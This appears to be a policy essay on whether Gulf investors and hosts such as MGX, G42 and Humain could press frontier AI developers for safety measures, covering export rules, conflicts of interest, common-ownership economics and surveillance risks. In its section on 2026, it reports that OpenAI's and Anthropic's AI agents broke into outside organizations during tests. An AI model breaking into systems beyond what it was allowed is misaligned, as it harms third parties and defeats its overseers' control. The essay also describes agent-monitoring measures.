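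BIS named the UAE's support in the war with Iran as a reason for upgrading its export status in July. The UAE had first lobbied Washington against starting the war. After Iran attacked it, the UAE carried out dozens of airstrikes, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to Hindustan Times. Emirati officials then went directly to the White House to ask for a better export status, citing the trade benefits that India got after becoming a Major Defense Partner.

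The Trump family's business with Abu Dhabi is the most disputed part of the relationship. Four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company the family had recently started. Trump later reported $263 million of income from the sale. MGX also used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), reprinted from CNBC. A stablecoin's issuer usually invests the dollars behind it and keeps the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in use.

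After the July rule, Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said at a House hearing that it "smells like" an illegal pay-to-play scheme. The White House denies any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official who oversees export controls, told the hearing that he hadn't discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty executives.

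The president has a financial conflict of interest because his family received a large sum from the brother of a ruler who wanted something from the US government. But no public evidence shows that the payment bought the July rule. The rule came 18 months after the deal and four months after Iran first struck the UAE, and the war alone could explain its timing. Kessler's answer doesn't settle the matter either, since the White House could have made the decision without him.

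Critics of the rule think the UAE got too good a deal. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, say it is unclear what the United States received. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, in *How Iran Blew Up Trump’s Gulf AI Deals*, argue that Washington gave away all of its leverage and got nothing in return. The claim about leverage seems overstated, because G42 has to come back in April 2027 and everyone on the list still needs new generations of chips. The criticism of what Washington got is stronger, because the UAE had already provided much of its military help by July and nothing in the rule obliges it to provide more.

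The UAE has used its influence in Washington mainly to get chips. If it also used that influence to defend a safety condition, it would have less influence left for renewing G42's access to chips.

### Since the midterms

Before the 3 November midterm elections, Democratic lawmakers said that if they won control of Congress, they would investigate whether the World Liberty deal had affected chip approvals. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that he couldn't imagine a complete reversal even if Democrats took the House. He sees a "genuine lock-in effect" between the Gulf and the large American cloud companies. Soliman is also a director at the advisory firm McLarty Associates and has argued for more American AI infrastructure in the Gulf, but the spending he cites is real.

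The first rule after the elections supports his view so far. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule preserved the UAE's exemptions while adding license requirements for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Holland & Knight also lists a new license requirement for the UAE, but it largely replaces one that BIS had based on the Diffusion Rule's text. But BIS warned that it might downgrade countries that tolerate evasion of the new controls, which could include the UAE.

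Morrison Foerster noted predictions of intense congressional oversight. Committees can demand documents and embarrass officials, which might make BIS more cautious about renewing G42's exemption. Changing the rules by law is harder because the president could veto the bill, so Congress is more likely to affect the UAE's access through oversight than through legislation.

### Could a Gulf state defy Washington over safety?

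Suppose Abu Dhabi told OpenAI in January 2027 that G42 wouldn't switch on any more capacity until outside experts had tested OpenAI's next model. If Washington wanted the same tests, or had no strong view, the export rules wouldn't hinder Abu Dhabi. If Washington thought the demand was holding back an American company, it could simply let G42's exemption expire on 6 April, and G42's suppliers would have to apply for licenses again. BIS would review the applications with a presumption of approval, but it could delay its decisions.

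G42 would also have trouble replacing OpenAI. It could use the chips for its own cloud or find another tenant on the list, but it would need a license to transfer them to a UAE company that wasn't on it. China couldn't supply enough good chips, and chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approvals as Nvidia's. Soliman describes sovereignty as "a spectrum of growing autonomy" and expects the Gulf to gain more of it through freely available models, cheap energy and its own capital. That may be right in the long run, but none of these can replace chip shipments in the near term.

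Punishing the UAE would also hurt Washington, which wants Emirati investment, military bases and help against Iran. G42's American shareholders, Microsoft and Silver Lake, would lobby to keep the chips coming. EnterpriseAM adds that Gulf money supports American AI companies, whose success has helped to hold up the US stock market. Washington would probably not start a serious dispute over a modest demand, such as a requirement to report accidents at Stargate UAE to an Emirati regulator. It would be more likely to do so over a demand that delayed a flagship model, because the administration allowed the chips into the UAE partly to help American AI companies expand.

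A Gulf investor could defend a condition on its funding more easily than a condition on hosting. MGX doesn't need an export license to offer OpenAI extra funding for outside tests, and BIS has no direct say over the terms. The US government could still respond by delaying MGX's own chip applications or having CFIUS scrutinize its next investment more closely. It would have less reason to do so if the tests were optional and OpenAI had agreed to them.

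Saudi Arabia would have less room than the UAE to exert influence. BIS could revoke Humain's license without changing any published rule, and Saudi Arabia has no list of exempt American companies whose lobbyists would defend its chip supply.

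## What have Gulf states asked for in return?

Gulf states have asked for profits, chips, data centers, local AI services and goodwill in Washington. There is no public sign that any of them has made its money or hosting conditional on how a frontier developer tests, secures or releases its models. In October 2026 a senior Emirati official called for independent testing of frontier models, but he was addressing governments in general and didn't suggest that Abu Dhabi use its investments or data centers to get it.

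### The known terms

Only some of the terms below come from signed agreements. Others come from announcements, press reports or requests that officials have made in public.

| What the Gulf side wants | Example | Who can grant it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | MGX's gain of about $20 billion on Anthropic | Developers, by selling shares | MGX confirmed the gain |
| Chips | Easier exports to the UAE since July 2026 | Washington | Published rule |
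| Local computing | OpenAI as a tenant at Stargate UAE, with an option to lease more in the region | Developers | OpenAI announced the site; the option comes from unnamed people |
| Local versions of models | A ChatGPT adapted for the UAE | Developers | Press reports |
| Jobs and training | American companies opening in Abu Dhabi | Developers and other companies | Public requests |
| Political favor | Better standing in Washington | The US government | Inferred |
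| Safety | None known | Developers | None |

Developers can't grant everything in the table, because Washington controls chips and political favor. Abu Dhabi may therefore get part of its reward for funding OpenAI from the White House, and that part wouldn't appear in its contract with OpenAI. MGX's stake in the joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States may be another example. The National reported that the venture helped keep TikTok operating there, which solved a political problem for President Trump. Nobody has shown that MGX got anything for this apart from its shares.

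Abu Dhabi probably wants computing power most. *Mubadala CEO* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, considers computing a bigger bottleneck to the AI industry's expansion than energy or capital, both of which the UAE already has. In July the UAE's minister of state for AI, Omar Al Olama, told the United Nations that access to technology and infrastructure must have priority (Combs, 2026, *Tyrannical AI can be avoided, UAE minister tells UN*).

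Humain also wants customers for its machines. The American software company Adobe plans to move some of its regional AI work to Humain, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026). Humain and the French developer Mistral have also agreed to develop "sovereign" AI for Saudi Arabia and the wider region.

Requests for jobs are easier for a developer to meet, because it can open an office or run courses without changing how it builds its models. *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that a UAE delegation was encouraging American companies to set up in Abu Dhabi when Anthropic listed in November. Saudi Arabia's 2025 agreements with Google and Amazon combined new data centers with training for Saudi workers.

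### ChatGPT in the UAE

When OpenAI announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, it promised that the UAE would be the first country to have ChatGPT nationwide, although people there could already use it. Some outlets took this to mean that every resident would get the paid version, ChatGPT Plus, for free, but the announcement didn't mention free subscriptions. At the list price of $20 a month, subscriptions for about 11 million residents would have been worth $2.6 billion a year.

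In early 2026, press reports citing unnamed sources described a version of ChatGPT that OpenAI and G42 were adapting for the UAE. According to the reports, it would handle the local Arabic dialect and might limit what it would discuss.

A limit on content changes how a model behaves, as a safety condition might, but a chatbot that refuses to criticize a ruler is no less able to help with a cyberattack. The limit is also much easier for a developer to accept than a safety condition. OpenAI could add some training or a filter to the Emirati version and leave the main model alone, whereas having to pass a test before releasing the main model could delay its sales everywhere.

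### Mistral's priority access

The clearest term on access to computing capacity in MGX's known deals favors a developer. MGX, Mistral and the French state investment bank Bpifrance plan to build up to 3 gigawatts of capacity through a French venture called Campus AI, and Mistral will get priority access, according to Varghese. The original plan in 2025 was for 1.4 gigawatts.

Priority matters when there isn't enough capacity for everyone. Suppose 1 gigawatt is running, Mistral wants 400 megawatts, and other customers want 900. If the operator cut everyone by the same proportion, Mistral would get about 308 megawatts. With priority, it would get all 400, and the others would share the remaining 600. A full contract would also have to set the price, how long the priority lasts, and what happens to capacity that Mistral reserves but doesn't use.

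Mistral was probably in a strong position to ask for this, because the campus is in France and a French state bank is helping pay for it. The term is easier to enforce than a promise of careful testing, because both sides can measure how much computing Mistral asked for and how much it got.

### Becoming hard to replace

Most of the Gulf's requests fit one strategy. The UAE and Saudi Arabia can't match the United States or China at designing chips or building the best models, so they are trying to become indispensable suppliers of money and energy to the leading AI countries. If they succeeded, Washington would have to keep allowing chip exports to them, because stopping the exports would also hurt American companies. The Gulf states would also have more freedom to deal with other powers, including China.

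There is good evidence that they want this. Abu Dhabi's 2025 deals covered data centers at home, in France and in the United States, and Saudi Arabia set up Humain the same year. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told a Dubai conference in October 2026 that the UAE could export intelligence instead of energy and that American partners were coming to it for computing (Abigael, 2026, *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence*).

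Both countries have also kept some ties with China. G42's Chinese holdings went to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees, and Saudi funds have invested in Chinese AI companies.

The evidence that the strategy has worked is much weaker. It consists mostly of large deals, which don't necessarily make developers dependent on the Gulf. Frontier developers got most of their 2026 funding elsewhere, and most of the Gulf's planned data centers are unfinished. If Al Mubarak is right about the bottleneck, the Gulf has plenty of the resources developers can find most easily but has to import the ones that are harder for them to get.

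The strategy also gives a Gulf state little reason to ask developers for safety measures. A country that wants developers to rely on it has to be easy to work with, at least until they depend on it. If Abu Dhabi asked OpenAI to hold back a model, OpenAI would have a reason to build its next site elsewhere.

### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI found that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests. Both companies paused some of their training over the summer.

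In September, Dario Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* (2026). In July, more than 1,000 employees of major AI companies had signed a petition asking for a way to slow down, according to Khaleej Times' *AI race only speeding up, not slowing down, say industry executives* (2026).

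It was a good time for a Gulf investor to ask for more caution, because a shareholder could support a slowdown without opposing the companies' leaders. Abu Dhabi also had more bargaining power than usual with OpenAI, which paused more of its training in September, the month it set out to raise $30 billion. The UAE's reaction matters most because the country is more exposed than any other Gulf state to the leading private AI developers, according to Semafor.

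Emirati officials didn't support a slowdown. Faisal Al Bannai advises the UAE's president and heads the government council that oversees the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), an Abu Dhabi research center that develops its own models. On 6 October he told a conference that "nobody is going to slow down", according to Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026).

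Two days later Al Olama told CNBC that the UAE wasn't asking companies to slow down, as Al Bayan's *عمر العلماء* (2026) reported. Asked about recent leaks and break-ins involving AI labs, he said people greatly exaggerated what AI systems could do. On 14 October he argued that the debate shouldn't be about speed, because "that train has left the station" and the US president was determined not to lose a race with China, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026).

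Neither man wanted to leave everything to the developers. Al Bannai argued that a model's developer shouldn't be the only one to declare it safe. He wanted independent reviews, common benchmarks and safety standards that change with the technology, with more scrutiny for AI in places such as hospitals. His proposals are close to what a safety condition would require, except that nothing would happen to a developer that refused. He could have suggested that MGX ask for an independent review before its next investment, or that G42 ask for one before hosting a new model.

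Interviewing Al Bannai, CNN's Becky Anderson pointed out that a government can be an investor, regulator, customer and builder of AI at the same time. He accepted that this caused a tension, but didn't think anyone would wait for perfect rules. These overlapping roles give Abu Dhabi more ways to impose conditions than an ordinary investor has, and also more to lose if a developer leaves.

Al Olama put more weight on accountability. He complained that AI companies call themselves labs, which makes them sound like nonprofits working for the public, when they are businesses looking for revenue. In *'Minimise catastrophes'*, Christou (2026) reports that he also wanted companies to answer for their guardrails, and warned that people would lose trust if an AI system "exits the sandbox" (escapes a closed test environment) and harms someone. This kind of accountability mostly affects a company after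 something has gone wrong, while a safety condition is meant to change what it does beforehand.

Al Olama wants governments to set a deadline for global AI rules, and to start with weapons that can decide to kill. He thinks a country that signs up to such rules is at a disadvantage if its adversary doesn't. A Gulf host would have a similar problem if it were the only one to impose a safety condition.

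These remarks may also reflect what the US government wanted to hear. G42's easy access to chips is due to end in April 2027, and an Emirati minister who publicly supported a slowdown might have annoyed US officials, who will decide whether to extend it. We therefore can't tell from public remarks what officials asked developers to do in private.

### What MGX said and bought

MGX sounded most interested in safety in May, before the break-ins. When it joined Anthropic's $65 billion round, it posted that it was excited to support Anthropic's "continued investment in safety and interpretability research", along with more computing for Claude and the growth of Anthropic's products and partnerships, The National reported. Interpretability research tries to work out how a model produces its answers. MGX was praising work Anthropic was already doing, and the quoted words don't suggest that it made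 this research a condition of investing.

The MGX board met in October, after the break-ins and the pauses. According to WAM, it noted "robust revenue growth" at OpenAI and Anthropic. WAM's account of the meeting didn't mention the break-ins or the pauses, but MGX's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, said that the ability to "responsibly harness" AI would define the pace of future progress.

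Official accounts of MGX's earlier board meetings also concentrated on growth, so the later focus on growth doesn't show that MGX lost interest in safety between May and October. In September 2025 MGX pointed to OpenAI's product momentum and revenue, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's 2nd board meeting of 2025* (2025). In February 2026 Sheikh Tahnoon highlighted revenue and productivity gains in industries that use AI, according to Sharjah24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX first board meeting of 2026* (2026). These accounts are publicity and might well have omitted even a long discussion of the break-ins.

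MGX's purchases are better evidence. In November it invested in OpenAI and bought more Anthropic shares. According to Varghese, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that investing over several rounds had kept MGX's average purchase price attractive. The break-ins evidently didn't deter MGX. It may have cared mostly about the price, or it may have thought the companies responded well, since a safety-minded investor would also want a developer to pause training after an accident.

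Sovereign funds outside the Gulf also praise developers' safety work. According to Chong, in *'IPO and beyond'*, Singapore's GIC has invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic, and its head of technology investment said that Anthropic's emphasis on developing AI responsibly had strengthened the fund's confidence. He described how GIC had helped Anthropic with infrastructure, introductions and expansion abroad, but didn't mention any conditions. Such praise doesn't commit an investor to act if a developer's safety work gets worse.

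### Safety rules for the Gulf's own AI

G42 and TII have made safety promises about the models they build themselves. Both signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and eleven other companies. The signatories promised to publish how they would assess severe risks, to set limits on the risks they would accept, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep it within those limits.

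G42 published its own safety framework in February 2025. It concentrates on the risk that a model could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The more dangerous a model's abilities, the stronger G42's safeguards against misuse and theft have to be. G42 is supposed to pause further development if it can't protect a model well enough, and to restrict the release if it can't prevent misuse well enough.

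These promises have little effect on the most capable models, because G42 and TII don't build them. Khaleej Times reported Al Bannai as saying that TII first competed at the frontier, then moved towards smaller, specialized models. Its largest Falcon-H1 model has 34 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), far fewer than the largest models elsewhere. G42's framework also doesn't bind OpenAI at Stargate UAE unless G42 writes it into the lease.

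The UAE's federal government has stricter rules for the AI agents it uses. Al Olama said in October that every agent the government deploys must connect to an "Agent Control Tower", and that both people and other agents carry out audits, according to WAM's *The currency of the future is trust* (2026). Khaleej Times reported that the control tower logs every action and "thought".

The government wants agents to deliver half of federal services within two years. Officials found that they could use some AI in about 70% of services and excluded the rest for now. They also don't let agents make decisions that could affect a person's livelihood.

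The control tower is a real safety requirement, because the government won't use an agent that isn't connected to it. Any company that wants to sell agents to the government has to accept this, regardless of Abu Dhabi's stake in the company. But the requirement only covers what agents do for the government, so it wouldn't have prevented the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, which happened during the developers' own tests.

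TII is also working on AgentGuard, a set of filters meant to stop agents from doing things they shouldn't. Al Bannai admitted it wouldn't cover every case.

The UAE would need deeper access to a frontier model to run its own checks. Al Bannai argued that a country that can't control a model's weights is "a hostage to someone else giving you a black box". He was talking about sovereignty, but access to the weights would also help Emirati experts look for dangerous behavior. It would also make the model easier to copy, so a developer would probably rather give that access to an independent tester than to a host government.

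### Could there be safety terms nobody has announced?

A private contract could contain a safety term that neither side has mentioned in public. The more likely such a term would be to become public, the more their silence suggests that it doesn't exist.

Suppose that, before looking at any news, we thought there was a 20% chance that MGX had obtained a safety term from a developer. If half of such terms become public, then out of 100 similar cases we would expect 10 with a public term, 10 with a secret one and 80 with none. Finding no public term rules out the first 10, so the chance that MGX has a term falls to 10 in 90, or about 11%. If only one in ten such terms becomes public, it falls only to 18 in 98, or about 18%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why we can infer little from the lack of news about terms that companies usually keep private.

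Powerful terms would be harder to hide than minor ones. If MGX could delay Anthropic's releases, Anthropic would probably have had to describe that right in its prospectus, and CFIUS might have wanted to review the investment. But a promise to send MGX a short summary of test results could stay undisclosed in a side letter for years. The lack of disclosure is therefore fairly good evidence that no Gulf investor can hold back an Anthropic model, but weak evidence that Anthropic has made no smaller promises.

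MGX also had reasons both to announce a safety term and to hide it. A promise of better testing would have been good publicity after the developers' own leaders had called for caution, but it might have annoyed Washington and made other AI companies more wary of MGX's money.

More has leaked about OpenAI's autumn round than about most Gulf deals. Reporters learned several of its terms and would probably have reported a safety condition if they had heard of one, because it would have been so unusual. But their sources may not have seen the side letters. Much less is public about the Saudi and Qatari investments, so it is harder to guess what their contracts contain.

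## Would Gulf investors gain from safer AI development?

A Gulf state would probably gain from more careful AI development, because a disaster would hurt it both as a country and as a shareholder. Abu Dhabi has an extra reason to accept delays because its fund MGX owns stakes in three competing developers. When one of them loses customers to another, MGX recovers some of the loss through its stake in the competitor. But a state that pushed for caution might lose chips, data-center tenants or American protection worth more to it than the reduction in risk.

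### Reasons for and against caution

Gulf cities get most of their drinking water from desalination plants, which depend on electricity and computer controls. If an AI model helped someone disable a Gulf country's plants, the country would have only a short time to find other water. Its sovereign wealth fund can sell its shares in a developer it no longer trusts, but the country would still be exposed to what the developer's models do.

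The developer would bear little of that damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as a market failure in which companies have less reason to invest in safety when the harm falls on other people or is hard to trace. A government whose water supply is at risk should therefore want more testing than a developer would choose to pay for.

Ruling families may also care more about the distant future than most investors do. At a discount rate of 3% a year, losing a dollar in twenty years is as bad as losing 55 cents today, compared with 15 cents at a rate of 10%. MGX's outside clients may be less patient than Abu Dhabi's rulers.

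Gulf states also have a lot to lose from a slowdown. Humain is building data centers for customers it mostly doesn't have yet. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) cites a forecast that the power load of Saudi data centers will grow by 29% a year from 2024 to 2030, and warns of enormous losses if demand doesn't keep up. Slower AI progress would make those losses more likely.

Phenomenal World also argues that Gulf rulers invest in American technology partly to secure American military protection, and calls the spending "protection money". This is an interpretation, but Saudi Arabia did get approval to buy advanced chips in the same month it signed a defense agreement with Washington. If the interpretation is right, a safety demand that annoyed the White House could put military protection at risk as well as access to chips.

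### Common owners and universal owners

*Common ownership* means that one investor holds shares in several competing companies. Suppose an airline cuts its fares and earns an extra $10 million, while its rival loses $15 million. An investor with equal stakes in both companies loses money overall, and would prefer that they compete less. Economists have made versions of this argument since at least *Financial transaction costs and industrial performance* (Rotemberg, 1984).

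The same reasoning applies to other kinds of harm. If a factory pollutes a river and ruins a fishery downstream, an investor who owns both will want the factory to take the fishery's losses into account. Hansen and Lott (1996) argued in *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers* that diversified shareholders want companies to maximize the value of the whole portfolio, rather than each company's value. An investor that owns a slice of most of the economy, often called a *universal owner*, can't escape the damage one company does to the rest, so it has a financial reason to prevent that damage.

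MGX is a common owner of AI developers, while Abu Dhabi as a whole is closer to a universal owner. Besides MGX, it owns Mubadala's portfolio and a national oil company, and it is responsible for governing a country. An AI disaster would damage all of these, but many of them would also benefit from better and cheaper AI. A universal owner therefore has reasons to want to avoid both disasters and delays.

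Race dynamics further separate a common owner's interests from a developer's. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that compete for a commercial prize and could all be ruined by the same catastrophe. Each gains by arriving earlier, partly because it takes the prize from the others. Each also counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, because the other two bear the rest.

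In the main scenario, the three developers race through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 6%. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by at least 0.083, while the three acting jointly would accept it for a reduction of 0.0025, about one thirty-third as much.

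An investor with equal stakes in all three developers would want the outcome the common rule produces, because it wouldn't matter to the investor which one won the prize. Patience would also matter more to the investor than to the developers, because the joint hurdle of 0.0025 is just the monthly discount rate, while most of a racing developer's hurdle comes from the prize.

The scenario's numbers are illustrative, and Gan took the 75% from a worked example by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the gap narrows, but a racing developer's hurdle is still about seven times the joint one.

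### The dispute over airline fares

The best-known evidence that common owners change how companies behave comes from American airlines. *Anti-Competitive Effects Of Common Ownership* (Azar, Schmalz and Tecu, 2017) compared changes in ownership with changes in fares on individual routes, and estimated that fares on the average route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been if the airlines had separate owners.

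They also used the 2009 merger of the asset managers BlackRock and Barclays Global Investors, which combined the firms' airline shares for reasons that had little to do with fares. This method gave a larger estimate of common ownership's effect on fares, 10% to 12%, although the merger itself raised fares by only about half a percent.

Azar and colleagues suggest that airline managers may compete less when no large shareholder pushes them to compete harder, so common owners wouldn't necessarily have to tell airlines to raise fares.

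Dennis, Schenone and Gerardi (2022), in *Revisiting the Effect of Common Ownership on Pricing in the Airline Industry*, argue that the link between common ownership and higher fares is probably spurious. The original measure combined the ownership of each airline with its share of the traffic on a route. When they rebuilt it, fares still rose with a version that used real traffic shares and made-up ownership, but not with one that used real ownership and made-up traffic shares. The link also weakened when they changed how they treated bankrupt airlines or what they assumed about shareholder control. The three economists who did the first study reject the tests with made-up data, so the dispute isn't settled.

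*Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* finds that airfares rose when investors owned more of several airlines, but fell when the airlines' owners also held more shares in other industries. An investor that owns hotels as well as airlines has a reason to want cheap flights. Similarly, Abu Dhabi, which invests in other industries as well as AI developers, may want AI to become cheaper and more capable sooner than an investor that owned only developers would.

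Even if Azar and colleagues are right, their results offer little encouragement for MGX. They attributed the effect to each airline's largest and longest-term shareholders and found no significant effect for very small ones. MGX probably owns 1% to 2% of Anthropic.

Common ownership is also normal in AI. At least 95 investors have put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026). Venture capital firms used to regard backing direct competitors as a conflict of interest, and one early investor in both asked Sam Altman and Dario Amodei for permission first. If common owners made developers much less eager to race, we would expect some sign of it by now. But many of these investors have little influence, and several of the largest, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google, sell the developers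 chips or computing, so they earn more when the developers expand.

### What a delay would cost MGX

The numbers in this example are invented. Three developers are each worth $1 trillion, and an investor holds 2% of each, or $60 billion in total. One developer delays a model to make it safer, which lowers its value by $100 billion. Customers who don't want to wait go to the other two developers, whose combined value rises by $60 billion.

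The investor loses 2% of $100 billion on the delaying company and gains 2% of $60 billion on the other two, for a net loss of $0.8 billion. If a disaster would make all three companies worthless, the investor breaks even when the delay cuts the chance of that disaster by about 1.3 percentage points ($0.8 billion divided by the $60 billion value of the three stakes). An investor who owns only 2% of the delaying company loses $2 billion on a $20 billion stake, and breaks even when the delay cuts the chance by 10 points.

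These thresholds don't depend on the size of the stake. An investor with 0.02% of each company would also need 1.3 points, because its losses and gains would shrink in the same proportion. A larger stake does give an investor more influence.

The thresholds change under other assumptions:

| What the investor owns or counts | Net cost of the delay | Value at risk | Cut in the chance of disaster needed |
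|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the delaying company only | $2 billion | $20 billion | 10 points |
| 2% of all three | $0.8 billion | $60 billion | 1.3 points |
| 2% of all three, but half of the $60 billion goes to outside rivals | $1.4 billion | $60 billion | 2.3 points |
| 2% of all three, but all of it goes to outside rivals | $2 billion | $60 billion | 3.3 points |
| 3% of the delaying company, 1% of each of the others | $2.4 billion | $50 billion | 4.8 points |
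| 1% of the delaying company, 3% of each of the others | Gain of $0.8 billion | $70 billion | None |
| 2% of all three, plus $50 billion for lives lost | $0.8 billion | $110 billion | 0.7 points |

Outside rivals weaken the argument. Google, Meta and Chinese companies would take some of the customers during a delay, which makes it more expensive for MGX. They could also cause the disaster themselves, so a delay at one company might remove little of the danger. In Gan's main scenario, a developer that slows down alone achieves only about 27% of the risk reduction that a common rule would. A common owner should therefore try to slow all its companies at once, which would require influence over all of them.

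Abu Dhabi may also own part of an outside rival. Phenomenal World reports that the Chinese holdings G42 passed to Lunate included shares in ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models.

Unequal stakes can give an investor a bad reason to ask for safety measures. If an investor owned 1% of one developer and 3% of each of its rivals, it would profit when the first developer delayed a model, even if the delay prevented no harm. If MGX asked Anthropic to hold back a model, Anthropic might reasonably wonder whether MGX was trying to help OpenAI. It would be hard to tell, because the sizes of MGX's stakes are not all public.

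A state values more than its portfolio, so the last row adds 10,000 deaths in the investor's own country, valued at $5 million each. Those figures are arbitrary, but counting any deaths makes the delay more attractive. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, argue that companies should serve what their shareholders care about, which may include preventing harm to others. Their argument applies when a company can't easily separate the harm from how it makes money. That seems true here, because MGX couldn't use its profits to undo a disaster.

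Most accidents would leave the three companies worth something. If a disaster halved their value, the common owner would need a cut of 2.7 points. Common ownership can make an investor care less about accidents that hurt only one developer. Suppose poor security at one company causes a scandal that costs it $100 billion in value, and $60 billion of that shifts to the other two. The common owner loses $0.8 billion, while an investor with the same percentage stake in only that company loses $2 billion. MGX therefore has the most reason to worry about disasters that would damage the whole industry.

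Applying pressure can also cost a common owner money. If the delay cut the chance of total loss by 3 percentage points, it would be worth $1.8 billion to the investor with 2% of all three companies, or $1 billion after subtracting the delay's $0.8 billion cost. If pushing for the delay cost Abu Dhabi more than $1 billion in lost hosting business or chips, it would do better to stay quiet and hope another shareholder pushed instead, and the other shareholders can reason the same way.

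### Rivalry between Abu Dhabi and Riyadh

The Gulf states differ in their financial interest in caution. QIA, like MGX, holds shares in more than one frontier developer, while Humain's only known holding is in SpaceX. In the worked example, that makes Saudi Arabia more like the investor that needs 10 points. Humain would probably rather see xAI catch up with its rivals than the whole industry slow down.

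Abu Dhabi and Riyadh are also competing to host AI data centers. Phenomenal World estimates that Humain's 2034 target would give Saudi Arabia 6% to 7% of the world's AI computing, behind only the United States and China. The UAE wants to be the region's center for AI as well. If both governments asked developers for outside tests, a developer couldn't avoid them by moving from one country to the other, but if only Abu Dhabi asked, Riyadh could advertise that it didn't ask for tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same problem more generally, noting that countries may be reluctant to slow their own AI development when others don't appear to be taking similar measures.

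xAI could already use this rivalry, because it has investors in both countries and could build in either. OpenAI has a foothold in both countries too, because Saudi data centers run its free-to-download models, as Phenomenal World reports.

The rivalry between Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi has limits. Saudi Arabia is still behind on chip access, so it couldn't immediately take a tenant that needs a gigawatt of power from Abu Dhabi. The two governments could also agree on a minimum safety standard for tenants, as oil producers sometimes agree on output. But oil producers often cheat on such agreements, and a country's oil exports are easier to estimate than how carefully its tenants test their models.

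Qatar might find it easiest to ask for caution, because it owns stakes in competing developers and has less data center business to lose than its neighbors. But it depends on the United States for its defense, and outsiders don't know how large its stakes are.

### Surveillance in the name of safety

Some critics would rather Gulf governments had no influence over AI developers, whatever the stated purpose. The Intercept's *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI* accuses Anthropic of a double standard for warning about authoritarian governments using AI while Abu Dhabi owns part of the company. The UAE bans political parties and punishes dissent, and the US State Department has cited credible reports of disappearances, arbitrary detention and censorship there.

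Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, told The Intercept that the UAE, like China, is "at the forefront of AI-based authoritarian surveillance". He agrees with Anthropic that the United States should restrict chip exports to China, but he thinks Abu Dhabi's stake makes Anthropic's arguments against authoritarianism look more cynical than sincere.

The surveillance allegations involve the people and companies behind MGX. The Intercept cites a 2020 investigation by Bill Marczak of Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, that put Sheikh Tahnoon at the center of hacking and surveillance operations. Marczak also linked him, through G42, to ToTok, a messaging app that the Emirati government used to spy on people, according to The New York Times. A former G42 engineer told WIRED that AI analyzed all the app's voice, video and text chats for anything the government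 considered suspicious. G42 declined to comment to The Intercept, and MGX didn't respond.

A government with this record could present a demand for surveillance as a demand for safety. Developers already check some conversations for signs that a user is planning a cyberattack or trying to make a weapon. A host government could ask for copies of what they find, then widen the definition of a dangerous user to include its critics. It could also describe political censorship as harm prevention. A detailed report on how a model breaks into computers would help inspectors judge the danger, but it would also help an intelligence agency use the model for hacking.

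In defense of working with the Gulf, the UAE's ambassador to Washington points to his country's commitment to American technology. Supporters can also point to G42's break with Huawei, which wouldn't have happened if American companies had refused to deal with G42. But breaking with Huawei was a condition about China, and there is no sign that it limited surveillance inside the UAE. Phenomenal World reports that the UAE also kept working with China on drones, 5G networks and military technology.

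In a 2025 memo, Anthropic's Amodei replied that it's hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success. The Intercept thinks MGX's stake is probably small and its influence limited. That makes surveillance less of a worry, but it would also prevent MGX from making Anthropic test its models more carefully.

The objection is more serious when a Gulf state is a host, regulator or customer. Abu Dhabi can ask for restrictions on a local chatbot, or for records of how its residents use it, without owning shares in the developer. It might not need to mention safety, because a developer that wants to do business there has to follow local law.

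### Does Gulf money speed up the race?

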